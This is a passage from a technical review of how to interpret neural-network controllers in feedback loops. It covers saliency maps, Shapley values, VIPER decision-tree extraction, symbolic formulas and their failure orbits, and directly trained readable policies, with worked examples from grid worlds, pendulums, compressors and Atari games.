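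Another of their cases could arise only in a closed loop. An agent sees a cue at the start of a wide corridor and must act on it at the far end, where it can no longer see the cue. A network with no memory still succeeded in at least 97% of runs. It had learned to keep the agent on a different side of the corridor for each cue, so the agent's position stored the information. When the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall halfway along, the success rate dropped to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other. A network with memory recovered from the same push. Searching inside the first network would not have revealed the stored cue, because it was held in the plant, as the agent's position.

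Even in grid worlds, which have only a few discrete variables, the analyst has to think of the right hypothesis, such as the role of the wall. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) proposes similar tests for a much harder setting, controlling air that flows near or above the speed of sound. An analyst could blank out or disturb single sensors, hold the actuators at a fixed value, or delay their commands, then observe both the network and the flow. For instance, if a shock wave is oscillating on a wing, shifting the timing of the control jets could show whether the network follows the shock or only a signal that accompanies it. Jagtap warns that such tests must allow for feedback, because the network alters the flow it then senses.

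Feedback can make the results ambiguous. If an analyst clamps the motor in the pendulum example, the rod falls under any controller, so the analyst learns nothing about the network from the fall. Delays cause a similar problem. Kennaway's simulated controller becomes unstable once the delay exceeds roughly one divided by its gain, or a hundredth of a second at the gain used. An analyst who delays a network's commands and sees the loop fail may therefore have learned only that the loop has a high gain. Applying the same delay to a conventional controller would help show whether the failure is specific to the network. Jagtap recommends comparing networks with conventional controllers because the latter have explicit gains and delays.

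Jagtap also suggests a closed-loop version of the usual masking test for explanations that rank inputs. Blanking out the top-ranked sensors should make control worse, and blanking out the bottom-ranked ones should not. This is a sensible minimum, but the test can fail when the controller can make do with other sensors. Sorokin and colleagues trained their plasma controller with random sensors missing, so it might keep working without a sensor it normally relies on.

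### When association is enough

Déletang and colleagues argue that observation alone could not have answered any of their six questions. But they chose the questions to make that point, and people who run controllers also ask simpler ones.

One question is what rule the controller follows. Regressing the controller's output u on its input y in the heating log gives a coefficient of −9, which is exactly right because y is the only input. When a controller has several inputs that rise and fall together, as braking and the brake light do, a log cannot show which one affects the command. But anyone who has the network can test this by feeding it one input without the other and reading the command, without running the plant.

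Association is also enough for forecasting, as long as the controller, the plant and the conditions stay the same. The misleading slope of −1/9 still predicts the temperature error from the heating well. One of Déletang and colleagues' agents had learned to collect rewards in the south of a room, and its observed success rate of 96.5% is the right forecast for rewards placed there, but not for rewards in the north, where its success rate was 23%.

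Fault detection is less straightforward. If the heater loses half its strength, the controller still follows u = −9y, so every new point in the log falls on the old line. An alarm triggered by departures from that line would detect a broken controller but miss the heater fault.

Researchers can estimate the effect of an action from a log if it contains enough measurements. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a house where someone sets the heating each morning according to the outdoor temperature. A regression of room temperature on outdoor temperature and heating recovers both effects, provided the person sets the heating slightly imprecisely. If the heating followed the outdoor temperature exactly, the regression could not separate their effects. The heating must also not respond to anything else that affects the room temperature.

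A feedback controller responds to everything else that affects the variable it controls. In one of Kennaway's simulations, that variable was exactly the sum of the controller's output and the disturbance, but the analyst could measure only 90% of the variation in the disturbance. Adding the output to the measured part of the disturbance gave a sum whose correlation with the variable was 0.13, compared with 1 when the whole disturbance was included. The better the controller, the smaller this correlation becomes.

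An operator who wants to know whether today's readings are normal can therefore often rely on the log. A certifier who asks what happens if a sensor fails needs an intervention, or a model accurate enough to replace one. An accident investigator needs more, because even a well-measured average effect does not show what a different action would have done in the run that went wrong.

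## What do saliency maps and Shapley values show about a controller?

Attribution methods score each of a network's inputs by its contribution to the output. When the input is an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map.

### Three ways to compute a saliency map

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines three kinds of saliency map for networks that play Atari games. The first uses gradients. It gives input j the score |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|, which is how fast the command π(s) changes with that input in state s. For the pendulum controller u = 20θ + 2ω, the lean θ scores 20 and its rate of change ω scores 2 in every state.

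Gradients can mislead even in this simple case. Suppose the network caps its command at 5 metres per second squared, the most the motor can deliver. At a lean of 20 degrees, the command has reached the cap, so a slightly larger or smaller lean doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore zero, although the lean is the only reason for the push. The scores also depend on the units. If θ is in degrees instead of radians, its score drops from 20 to 0.35, even though the controller behaves the same way.

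Perturbation saliency blurs a small patch of the image, records how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. Object saliency first locates known objects, such as a ball or an enemy, by matching them to templates. It then paints over each one with the background colour and measures the change in the network's estimates of the return from each action.

### What people read into the maps

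Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 claims treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, the evidence was just more saliency maps from other runs. The other two were tested by changing something in the game and observing the response.

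The usual maps can't support such claims because of the changes they make to the image. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention:

- A distortion changes pixels but leaves the state of the game alone, as blurring does.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept of interest, as when the whole scene is mirrored.
- A "fat-hand" intervention also changes the concept of interest, as when the player is teleported, so its effects are hard to attribute to one cause.

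Saliency maps mostly rely on distorting the image, but the claims people base on them are about features of the game, such as enemies and tunnels. To test these claims, Atrey and colleagues used versions of two games that let them edit the game's state, then had the game draw the new image.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps highlight tunnels through the wall, which fits a popular account that agents learn to open a tunnel and aim at it. But the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, it faded as the bricks moved left and grew stronger as they moved right. If the network had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming,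 but the researchers only compared maps and did not measure whether the agent still sent the ball towards the tunnel.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. On the saliency map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Its correlation with the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one correlation was statistically significant. The map had identified an input that affected the agent's play, but it didn't show how the play depended on that input.

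The researchers also thought enemies got brighter in the saliency maps as they came closer, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them, but measurements did not confirm this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's brightness and its distance ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them.

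### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that back each other up. If two sensors measure the same angle and the network uses whichever is working, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value avoids this by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For input i it is

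φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group C that leaves out i, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the group. The first is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i when all the inputs are put in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes when the inputs become known one by one in random order.

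*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the whole amount, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference must get nothing, and when games are added together, each player's shares must be added too.

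### What it means to remove an input

The Shapley formula needs the output for every subset of the inputs, but a trained policy is generally undefined when some of its inputs are missing, as *ReShap* (2026) points out. The usual solution is to fill in the missing inputs with values from other recorded states and average the resulting outputs. SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, does this as if the inputs were independent.

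In a physical system, a controller's inputs are rarely independent. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, studied a robot arm whose network receives both the joint angles and the distance from the gripper to the lever. When the lever is in a fixed place, the angles determine the distance. If the angles come from one moment and the distance from another, the combined inputs can describe a state that the arm cannot reach. The network still outputs a command, but that command shows only how it responds to an impossible state. Feedback makes the problem worse because the controller's actions create correlations between variables that are otherwise physically independent, such as the disturbance and the heating in a thermostat's log.

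Shapley values can instead be computed by filling in missing readings only with values that fit the known ones. This keeps the states realistic but changes what the scores mean. Suppose two sensors always report the same angle, the network reads only the first, and the command is 20 when the average command is 0. If missing readings are sampled independently of the known ones, the first sensor scores 20 and the second scores 0. If they are sampled to fit the known ones, each sensor scores 10, because either is enough to infer the angle. Someone who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs the scores from independent sampling, because the network ignores that sensor. The scores from realistic sampling show which readings carry the information behind the command.

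Remman and colleagues tried a third approach, causal SHAP, which estimates what the other inputs would be if someone set the known ones directly. The analyst has to supply the order in which the inputs affect one another. The researchers compared causal SHAP with ordinary SHAP on a real robot arm with eight inputs and four commands, at one moment each while it pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit than ordinary SHAP to the joint angles, which affect the distances, and less to the distances themselves. In the pull, ordinary SHAP gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the four commands.

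The paper says that causal Shapley values can agree better with human intuition, but the evidence is mixed. For the grasp, they ranked the lever's angle lowest overall, which the paper calls curious because the lever's position should matter for grasping it. The software also required listing the target angle as a possible cause of the arm's position, which it is not. The causal order covers only the inputs at one instant, so it leaves out the command's effect on the next readings.

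### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

An analyst must also decide which quantity to divide among the inputs. It can be the controller's command, the return it collects, or a prediction of that return, such as the value function. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier work had often left this choice unclear. In their later paper, they call the three quantities behaviour, outcome and prediction.

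A grid of four squares illustrates the difference. Squares 1 and 2 form the bottom row (y = 1), squares 3 and 4 form the top row (y = 2), and the goal lies to the north. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10. The best move is always north, which gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top.

The predicted return in square 1 can also be divided between x and y. With neither known, the agent could be in any of the four squares, and the average prediction is 8.5. Learning y first lowers it to 8. Learning x first leaves it at 8.5, because x gives no information about the row, and learning y then lowers it to 8. Learning y changes the prediction by −0.5 in both orders, so its Shapley value is −0.5. But the agent goes north and collects 8 whether or not it knows y, so the score of y is zero for both behaviour and outcome. The value of −0.5 therefore does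 not mean that the y reading makes the agent perform worse.

Their other main example is a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the car turns right, though the route to the left is just as short. At the second the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a right turn would take the car off the map and end the run. The rewards are the same as in the grid. If part of a sign is missing, the car is assumed to act as it does on average at the junctions that match the rest. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the two readings get equal scores:

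| What is divided | Score of each reading, first junction | Score of each reading, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return collected) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimate of the return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns but has no effect on the return, since both routes are equally long. Without the second sign, the car would turn the wrong way half the time and its average return would fall from 9 to 4. The two readings share that difference of 5.

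These numbers depend on the assumption about missing readings. If the car instead ignores distances and picks a turn at random when it cannot see the direction, the direction gets all the credit, with scores of 0.5 for behaviour at the first junction and 5 for outcome at the second. The car drives the same way under either assumption when the signs are complete, so we can't tell from a record of its normal driving which set of scores is right.

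Outcome is the closest of the three to what an engineer wants to know about a closed loop, because computing it means running the plant with a controller that is missing some sensor readings. But the 2025 definition withholds a sensor reading only in the state being explained. This works in a grid world, but a physical plant almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the reading would be missing for a single step, which lasts a tenth of a millisecond for the tokamak controller of Degrave and colleagues. Almost every sensor would then score close to zero. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that withholds the reading in every state, which suits a fast controller better.

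The 2025 theory extends behaviour scores to continuous commands, such as voltages, by dividing the average command among the controller's inputs. It gives no worked example, because that would require estimating how often the controller visits each region of a continuous state space. The theory also includes a proof that behaviour scores with realistic sampling average to exactly zero over the states the controller visits, so an engineer who wants an overall ranking of sensors has to average another quantity, such as the scores' absolute values.

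Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and one of their own mistakes shows how easy the values are to misread. In the 2023 paper, they wrote that a taxi's y coordinate mattered more than its x coordinate in a simple driving game because knowing y kept the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. They later found that they had accidentally swapped the two sets of scores. Their explanation had seemed convincing because it considered only some of the combinations of features that go into a Shapley value.

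### Cost and accuracy

Exact Shapley values require the controller's output for every subset of inputs, and each added input doubles the number of subsets. The 92 sensors of the TCV tokamak controller have about 5 × 10²⁷ subsets. With realistic sampling, the output for each subset must also be averaged over all the states that match it.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces most of this computation with two trained networks. The first predicts what the controller would do when some inputs are missing, and the second outputs the Shapley values of all the inputs at once. Outcome scores need another network, which estimates the return when some inputs are missing. Once trained, the networks can explain a new state almost immediately.

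In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, the exact values could also be computed, and the estimates had a mean squared error below 0.01. For a probability, a squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, or ten percentage points, which is less accurate than the squared figure suggests.

In larger versions of the game, the amount of training needed stayed almost constant as the number of inputs grew from 24 to 36. With 36 inputs and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, the first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million. Nobody can compute exact values at that size, so these results show that training converges but not that the scores are correct. In the small game, a variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states halved the training time and was more accurate. Most physical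 plants have continuous states, which are still a problem because recorded experience covers them too thinly.

### A compressed-air controller

Industrial work mostly uses older interpretability tools. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to run a tool factory's compressed-air supply. The plant has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kilowatts each, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The network receives the pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds and the current level of each compressor, and sets the compressors' output. The reward penalises electricity costs, excess pressure and frequent switching.

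The researchers trained the network in a simulator fitted to two weeks of factory measurements, then tested it on recorded demand. On a representative day, the network used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller by keeping the pressure lower, and it stayed below the 8-bar limit.

To explain the network, the researchers first fixed the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The network commanded more air as the forecast rose, especially at lower pressures. With one compressor the response was smooth, and with three it rose in jumps, which they interpret as further machines switching on. The test was useful because four of the five pressures were at or above the limit, where a well-run plant produces little data.

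They then averaged the gradients over 800 random states and computed SHAP values for 120 random states against a background of 1,024 others. Both methods ranked pressure first in every set-up, usually followed by the nearest forecast. The two methods disagreed in the set-up with three compressors and three forecast values, where only SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast. The SHAP values also had sensible signs, with low pressure raising the output and high pressure lowering it. In a network trained for only five rounds, SHAP ranked a compressor's level first.

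All of these probes test the network separately from the plant. Bezold and colleagues describe one further analysis as following "closed-loop control trajectories", but they varied the demand while holding the pressure constant, then varied the pressure while holding the demand constant. In the factory, the pressure depends on the difference between what the compressors supply and what the machines use, so it would not stay constant while demand rose and the compressors responded. The random states can also combine pressures, forecasts and compressor levels that never occur together. The network also has a memory component, and isolated states cannot show how its commands depend on earlier readings.

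The attributions therefore can't show whether the pressure settles or oscillates, how often the fixed-speed compressor switches, or what happens after a wrong forecast. A controller could cut its output too strongly or too late at high pressure, and its scores would still have the right signs. The researchers call the network "operationally safe", but the evidence for this is the simulated day, and the SHAP values add little to it.

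The scores show that the network responds to the forecast, which supports the conclusion that it anticipates demand, but they do not show whether the forecast saves energy. The researchers could test that by withholding the forecast in their simulator and comparing the electricity used.

### What attribution is good for

Attribution is most useful for choosing what to test. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) addressed the criticisms by Atrey and colleagues and paired saliency maps with experiments. They mainly used a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. They then added up the pixel scores for each object and compared groups of agents, so they did not have to interpret single images.

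In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so the game score alone would not have revealed this difference. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward and the others were unaffected. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The experiment confirmed a specific weakness that the maps had suggested, but it does not prove that the saliency on the bricks reflects the cause of the failure, because the algorithms also differ in other ways.

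Beylier and colleagues found a similar match in a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps still gave this ball some weight, and when an agent could play only one of the two balls, it sometimes went for the unrewarded one. The researchers could therefore trace this wasteful habit to an input the agents had no reason to use.

An engineer could use attribution in the same way on a physical controller. A high score for the previous command would be a reason to check for the copying that Wen and colleagues found in imitation learning, and a high score for an unreliable sensor would be a reason to simulate its failure. Ranking the sensors becomes more useful as their number grows. Disturbing each of TCV's 92 sensors in turn takes 92 simulated runs, but disturbing every pair takes 4,186, and attribution can help the engineer choose which pairs to test first. A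 low score is weaker evidence, because a sensor that contributes little in normal operation may become essential when another fails.

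## Can a neural controller be replaced by rules that a person can read?

Attribution scores rank a controller's inputs but don't show the rule that turns those inputs into commands. To get a rule, researchers fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a formula or a short program. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. Each test compares a reading with a threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that gives the action. The tests and leaves are called nodes. The smallest tree for the pendulum has three nodes: a test of whether the rod leans right, and a leaf for each direction of push.

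A surrogate can resemble the network in two ways. Action fidelity is how closely its actions match the network's on a given set of states. Closed-loop fidelity is how closely the plant's behaviour under the surrogate matches its behaviour under the network. A surrogate can have one without the other. Suppose the network follows the rule u = 11θ + 2ω from the earlier pendulum example. At a lean of one degree, the push from the surrogate u = 9θ + 2ω differs from the network's by only 0.035 metres per second squared, yet the rod falls. The push from the surrogate u = 30θ + 2ω differs by 0.33, but the rod stays up.

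### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that fits a tree with the closed loop in mind. It needs a trained network and a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. VIPER repeats five steps:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and each later round uses the latest tree.
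2. Label each of these states with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all of them, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). This is the return at stake in that state, the gap between following the network and taking the worst possible action.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard tree-learning algorithm.

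After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. For the video game Pong, the researchers used 80 rounds of ten games each.

The first three steps come from an older imitation method, DAgger, and deal with the shift in states when a new controller takes over. VIPER adds the fourth, the weighting. When the rod is nearly upright, a wrong push does little harm because the next push can correct it, but close to the angle beyond which the motor cannot recover, a wrong push can end the run. A small tree has few tests, and the weighting makes the learning algorithm use them where errors have serious consequences.

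Bastani and colleagues built a small decision problem to show why matching most actions is a poor goal. A walker starts in the middle of a row of squares and can go left, right or down. An exit below the second square from the left gives a reward of T, which is also the time limit. The rightmost square gives a reward of T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The best plan is to walk left to the square above the exit and then go down.

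With ten squares on each side, T is 33. A controller that always goes left agrees with the best plan in ten of the eleven squares it visits, but it goes past the exit and collects nothing. A controller that always goes right agrees in only one of its eleven squares but collects more than 32. Ranking the controllers by their share of wrong actions therefore puts the useless one first. If each error is instead weighted by the return it loses, the average loss per step is 1 for the left-going controller and α/T for the right-going one.

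The same difference appears in the theoretical guarantees. Let J be a controller's cost, meaning its return with the sign reversed, and let T be the number of steps in a run. For DAgger, the guarantee is

J(surrogate) ≤ J(network) + uTε + Õ(1)

where ε is the training error, roughly the share of wrong actions, u is the most that a single wrong action can cost, and Õ(1) is a remainder that hardly grows with T. In a balancing task, one wrong action can forfeit all the remaining reward, so u can be as large as T and the bound grows with the square of the run's length. For Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER, the guarantee is

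J(surrogate) ≤ J(network) + Tε′ + Õ(1)

where ε′ is the training error with each mistake weighted by what is at stake. In words, the surrogate's shortfall is at most the number of steps times its average weighted error, plus the remainder. The factor u has not vanished, because ε′ already includes the cost of mistakes. The second bound is better only if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states. Both bounds hold with high probability after enough rounds, and both assume a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have. VIPER is therefore a heuristic version of an algorithm with a guarantee.

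VIPER works well in practice. In Pong, with the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels, its tree got a perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAgger's needed 7,967. To score 20 points out of 21, VIPER's tree needed 127 nodes and DAgger's needed 3,459. A simplified Pong took 31 nodes, and keeping a pole upright on a moving cart took only three. In the hardest task, controlling a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

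### What the researchers proved about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides the possible states into boxes and takes the same action everywhere in a box, so a standard logic solver can check all the states at once.

In simplified Pong, the researchers used a solver to check whether the paddle could ever miss the ball. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and sometimes missed, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. Adding a test at the top of the tree for the states where it chose badly fixed the problem, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. The solver then proved that the repaired controller never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

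They also measured how far a state can move before the controller's action changes. This took just under three seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree. A leading tool for neural networks, run on a separately trained network, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The results for the pole on a cart were weaker. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. The researchers then trained another network and tree to balance the pole without moving the cart to the right. Both earned the maximum return, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. To get a stable controller, they fitted a tree with linear formulas in its leaves to a conventional controller instead of a network. Their stability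 proof covers starting states in which every variable is within 0.03 of its target.

### Formulas and the runs that never recover

A formula can be even shorter than a tree. Symbolic regression searches for one by combining variables, numbers and arithmetic operations until the result fits the data. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) uses it on a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the controller has to swing it up before balancing it.

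They first trained a deep network by reinforcement learning. An evolutionary search then looked for short formulas that reproduced the network's actions in states from its training. This imitation alone gave a poor controller, with an average return of −1,061 where the maximum is 0. As a last step, they adjusted the numbers in the formula to raise the return directly. With its numbers rounded, one of the resulting formulas for the motor's torque is

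a = −(8.4 sin θ + 2.1ω) cos θ + 0.24 sin θ

A person can read this. Near upright, cos θ is close to 1 and the torque opposes both the lean and the motion, much like the two-gain rule for the rod on a cart. When the pendulum hangs down, cos θ is −1, so the ω term changes sign and the motor pushes in the direction of each swing, making it larger.

In the simulator used for training, the formulas did nearly as well as the deep network. Cyranka and colleagues then changed only the numerical method the simulator uses to compute each step of the motion. They also tested a formula that Landajuela's group had published and a network with ten hidden neurons.

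| Controller | Average return, training scheme | Average return, other scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Landajuela's formula | −150 | −703 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient descent | −207 | −604 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The drop comes from starting states that lead to what the researchers call persistent solutions, runs that stay away from the upright position throughout. Some are periodic orbits, which repeat forever. To find them, the team used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the starting state with the worst total reward, then refined any nearly repeating run with Newton's method.

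A rounding error in the simulation could produce a false orbit, so they checked each candidate with a computer-assisted proof. Their program replaced every number with a small interval certain to contain the true value. It then checked whether a correction step brings any two guesses in a small region around the candidate closer together. If so, the region contains exactly one true orbit.

They proved that Landajuela's formula has periodic orbits when the simulator uses time steps of 0.01 seconds or less, although all 100 test runs with the original step of 0.05 seconds had brought the pendulum upright. Shorter steps follow the real physics more closely, so the formula's good record seems to depend on a coarse simulator. The formula tuned by gradient descent has a periodic orbit even in the simulator it was tuned in. The orbits attract nearby states, so a run can end up on one without starting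 exactly on it. The worst 1,000-step run that the search found for their own formulas scored −9,870, the same as a pendulum that hangs motionless throughout. The deep network's worst run in the same simulator scored −426.

They repeated the study on a cart that must swing its pole up, where the maximum return is 500. In the training simulator, the deep network averaged 383, compared with 334 for a formula and 333 for a network with 25 hidden neurons. In one of the formula's bad runs, the pole stayed almost upright while the cart moved away faster and faster. For the search, they had switched off the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track, because such a run would otherwise have been too short to stand out.

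The deep networks had faults too. For the cart, the team proved that the deep network has periodic orbits, though these are small oscillations near upright. When the team halved the time step, the search found a run in which the deep network did about as badly as the simpler controllers did at their worst.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. They tested only a few controllers on two tasks, and the order is not perfect, since the 25-neuron network had the worst run, not the formula. Failing to find a bad orbit also doesn't prove that there is none, and their interval method works poorly on wide networks. But the average returns in the table don't depend on a search or proof, and they support the same conclusion. Reading the formula would not have revealed the bad orbits, because they arise from the formula and the pendulum together.

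### Training readable controllers directly

These surrogates start as imitations of a network. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues instead trained trees directly by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a controller in small steps, and a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change the tree's action. Their method chooses the action using yes-or-no tests on single variables, but treats each test as a smooth function when calculating how to adjust it. Each leaf holds a short linear formula instead of a fixed action.

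On a simulated inverted pendulum with a maximum score of 1,000, a tree fitted once to recorded expert actions scored 155 with 256 leaves. A tree fitted with DAgger scored 777 with 32 leaves. The directly trained tree scored the full 1,000 with two leaves and 13 parameters. A single linear rule can balance a rod near upright, so this result is not very surprising. A network with only 79 weights also scored 1,000, so the task cannot show that trees can replace large networks.

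An earlier method, used for comparison, trains a tree with soft tests, which blend the two branches, and makes the tests hard only after training. That last step made the tree readable but ruined the controller. Its score fell from 1,000 to 5 on the pendulum and from 465 to −43,526 in a lane-keeping task.

Paleja and colleagues also report results from a simulated multi-lane traffic ring, where their tree beat the best network by about 3%, with 269 parameters against 3,266. That is a good result for a controller that a patient engineer could read. The 33% lead they report is over the average of three networks, one of which did very badly.

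Programs are another readable form. A tree is a simple program, since it can be written as nested if-else statements. Richer programs have had mixed results. Bastani and colleagues point out that earlier programs, which an automatic search had found to imitate a network, did worse than networks even at balancing a pole on a cart.

### Recent surrogates for trained networks

On simple tasks, decision trees now come close to the networks they imitate. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to ten trained networks. The tree matched its network's score at swimming (355) and nearly matched it at driving a car out of a valley (−102 against −101) and balancing a pole (488 against 500). In one version of a lunar landing task, the tree scored higher than the network (233 against 149).

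The gap was large on harder tasks. The HalfCheetah tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and a tree for a simulated walker scored 1,815 against 3,917. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree had come within 5% of its network's score, but that network scored less than half as much as this one, and VIPER's tree was nearly five times as large as this tree. A tree whose leaves each hold a constant action needs a great many leaves to approximate several joints moving smoothly at once.

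Ringer and Tokic also tried to make the trees smaller. Their method counts how often a run visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and undoes the change if the return falls too far. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, as the exit square was for the walker. In a second version of the landing task, the score was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116, and 206 with 32. Scores vary so much between runs that the rise at 32 leaves may be partly luck. A tree with 32 leaves may still be hard to read, since leaf count is only a rough proxy for how well a person understands a tree.

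A high return can also hide a change in behaviour. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a tree with at most seven levels of tests to a network that balances an inverted pendulum. They added noise to the network's actions while recording so that the data included recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra input that combines the pendulum's angle with its rate of change, because tests on one variable at a time handle that combination badly. The tree kept the pendulum up for all 1,000 steps in all 50 runs, as did the network.

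But the network had made small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other. Each leaf gives a fixed push, so the tree cannot reduce the push smoothly as the rod nears upright. The rod overshoots, crosses a threshold and is pushed back, and this repeats in a steady oscillation. The reward was one point for every step in which the rod stayed up, so it did not measure this difference. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out real hardware. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, though a filter also adds delay, which can destabilise a feedback loop.

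A decision tree with a linear formula in each leaf isn't limited to fixed pushes. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines these formulas with oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of several readings with a threshold. One oblique test can draw a slanted boundary that an ordinary tree would need many tests to approximate. ORCAID then merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both nearly as well as two separate formulas. For a car that must rock its way out of a valley, this leaves two rules, each with a linear formula for the push, and they perform as well as the original network.

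Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's return was as good as or better than that of ordinary trees and the rule learner RuleFit. Cubist, another rule learner, was competitive on most tasks and slightly better on HalfCheetah, though the difference was not statistically significant, and its models were always larger. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower error in a surrogate's actions did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations add up and put the controlled system on a different path. They suspect this is why several surrogates did badly on a double pendulum, where slight errors quickly upset the balance.

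Decision trees may suit slow systems better than fast ones. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) fitted trees to a network that controls a simulated heat pump. The controller chooses among five power levels using four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. The researchers used 14 days kept out of training to compare trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests.

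Earlier trees of this kind were full, with every branch equally deep. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead add one test at a time, at the leaf that differs most from the network. With enough tests, these uneven trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size, and they approached it faster as tests were added. A room warms slowly, so a brief error by the tree does less damage than it would with a falling rod.

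### Controllers computed from a model

Readability is also a problem for controllers that no one trained. If engineers have a complete model of a plant with a limited number of states, an algorithm can calculate which actions are safe or optimal in each state. The output is typically a huge table. The software dtControl turns such tables into decision trees.

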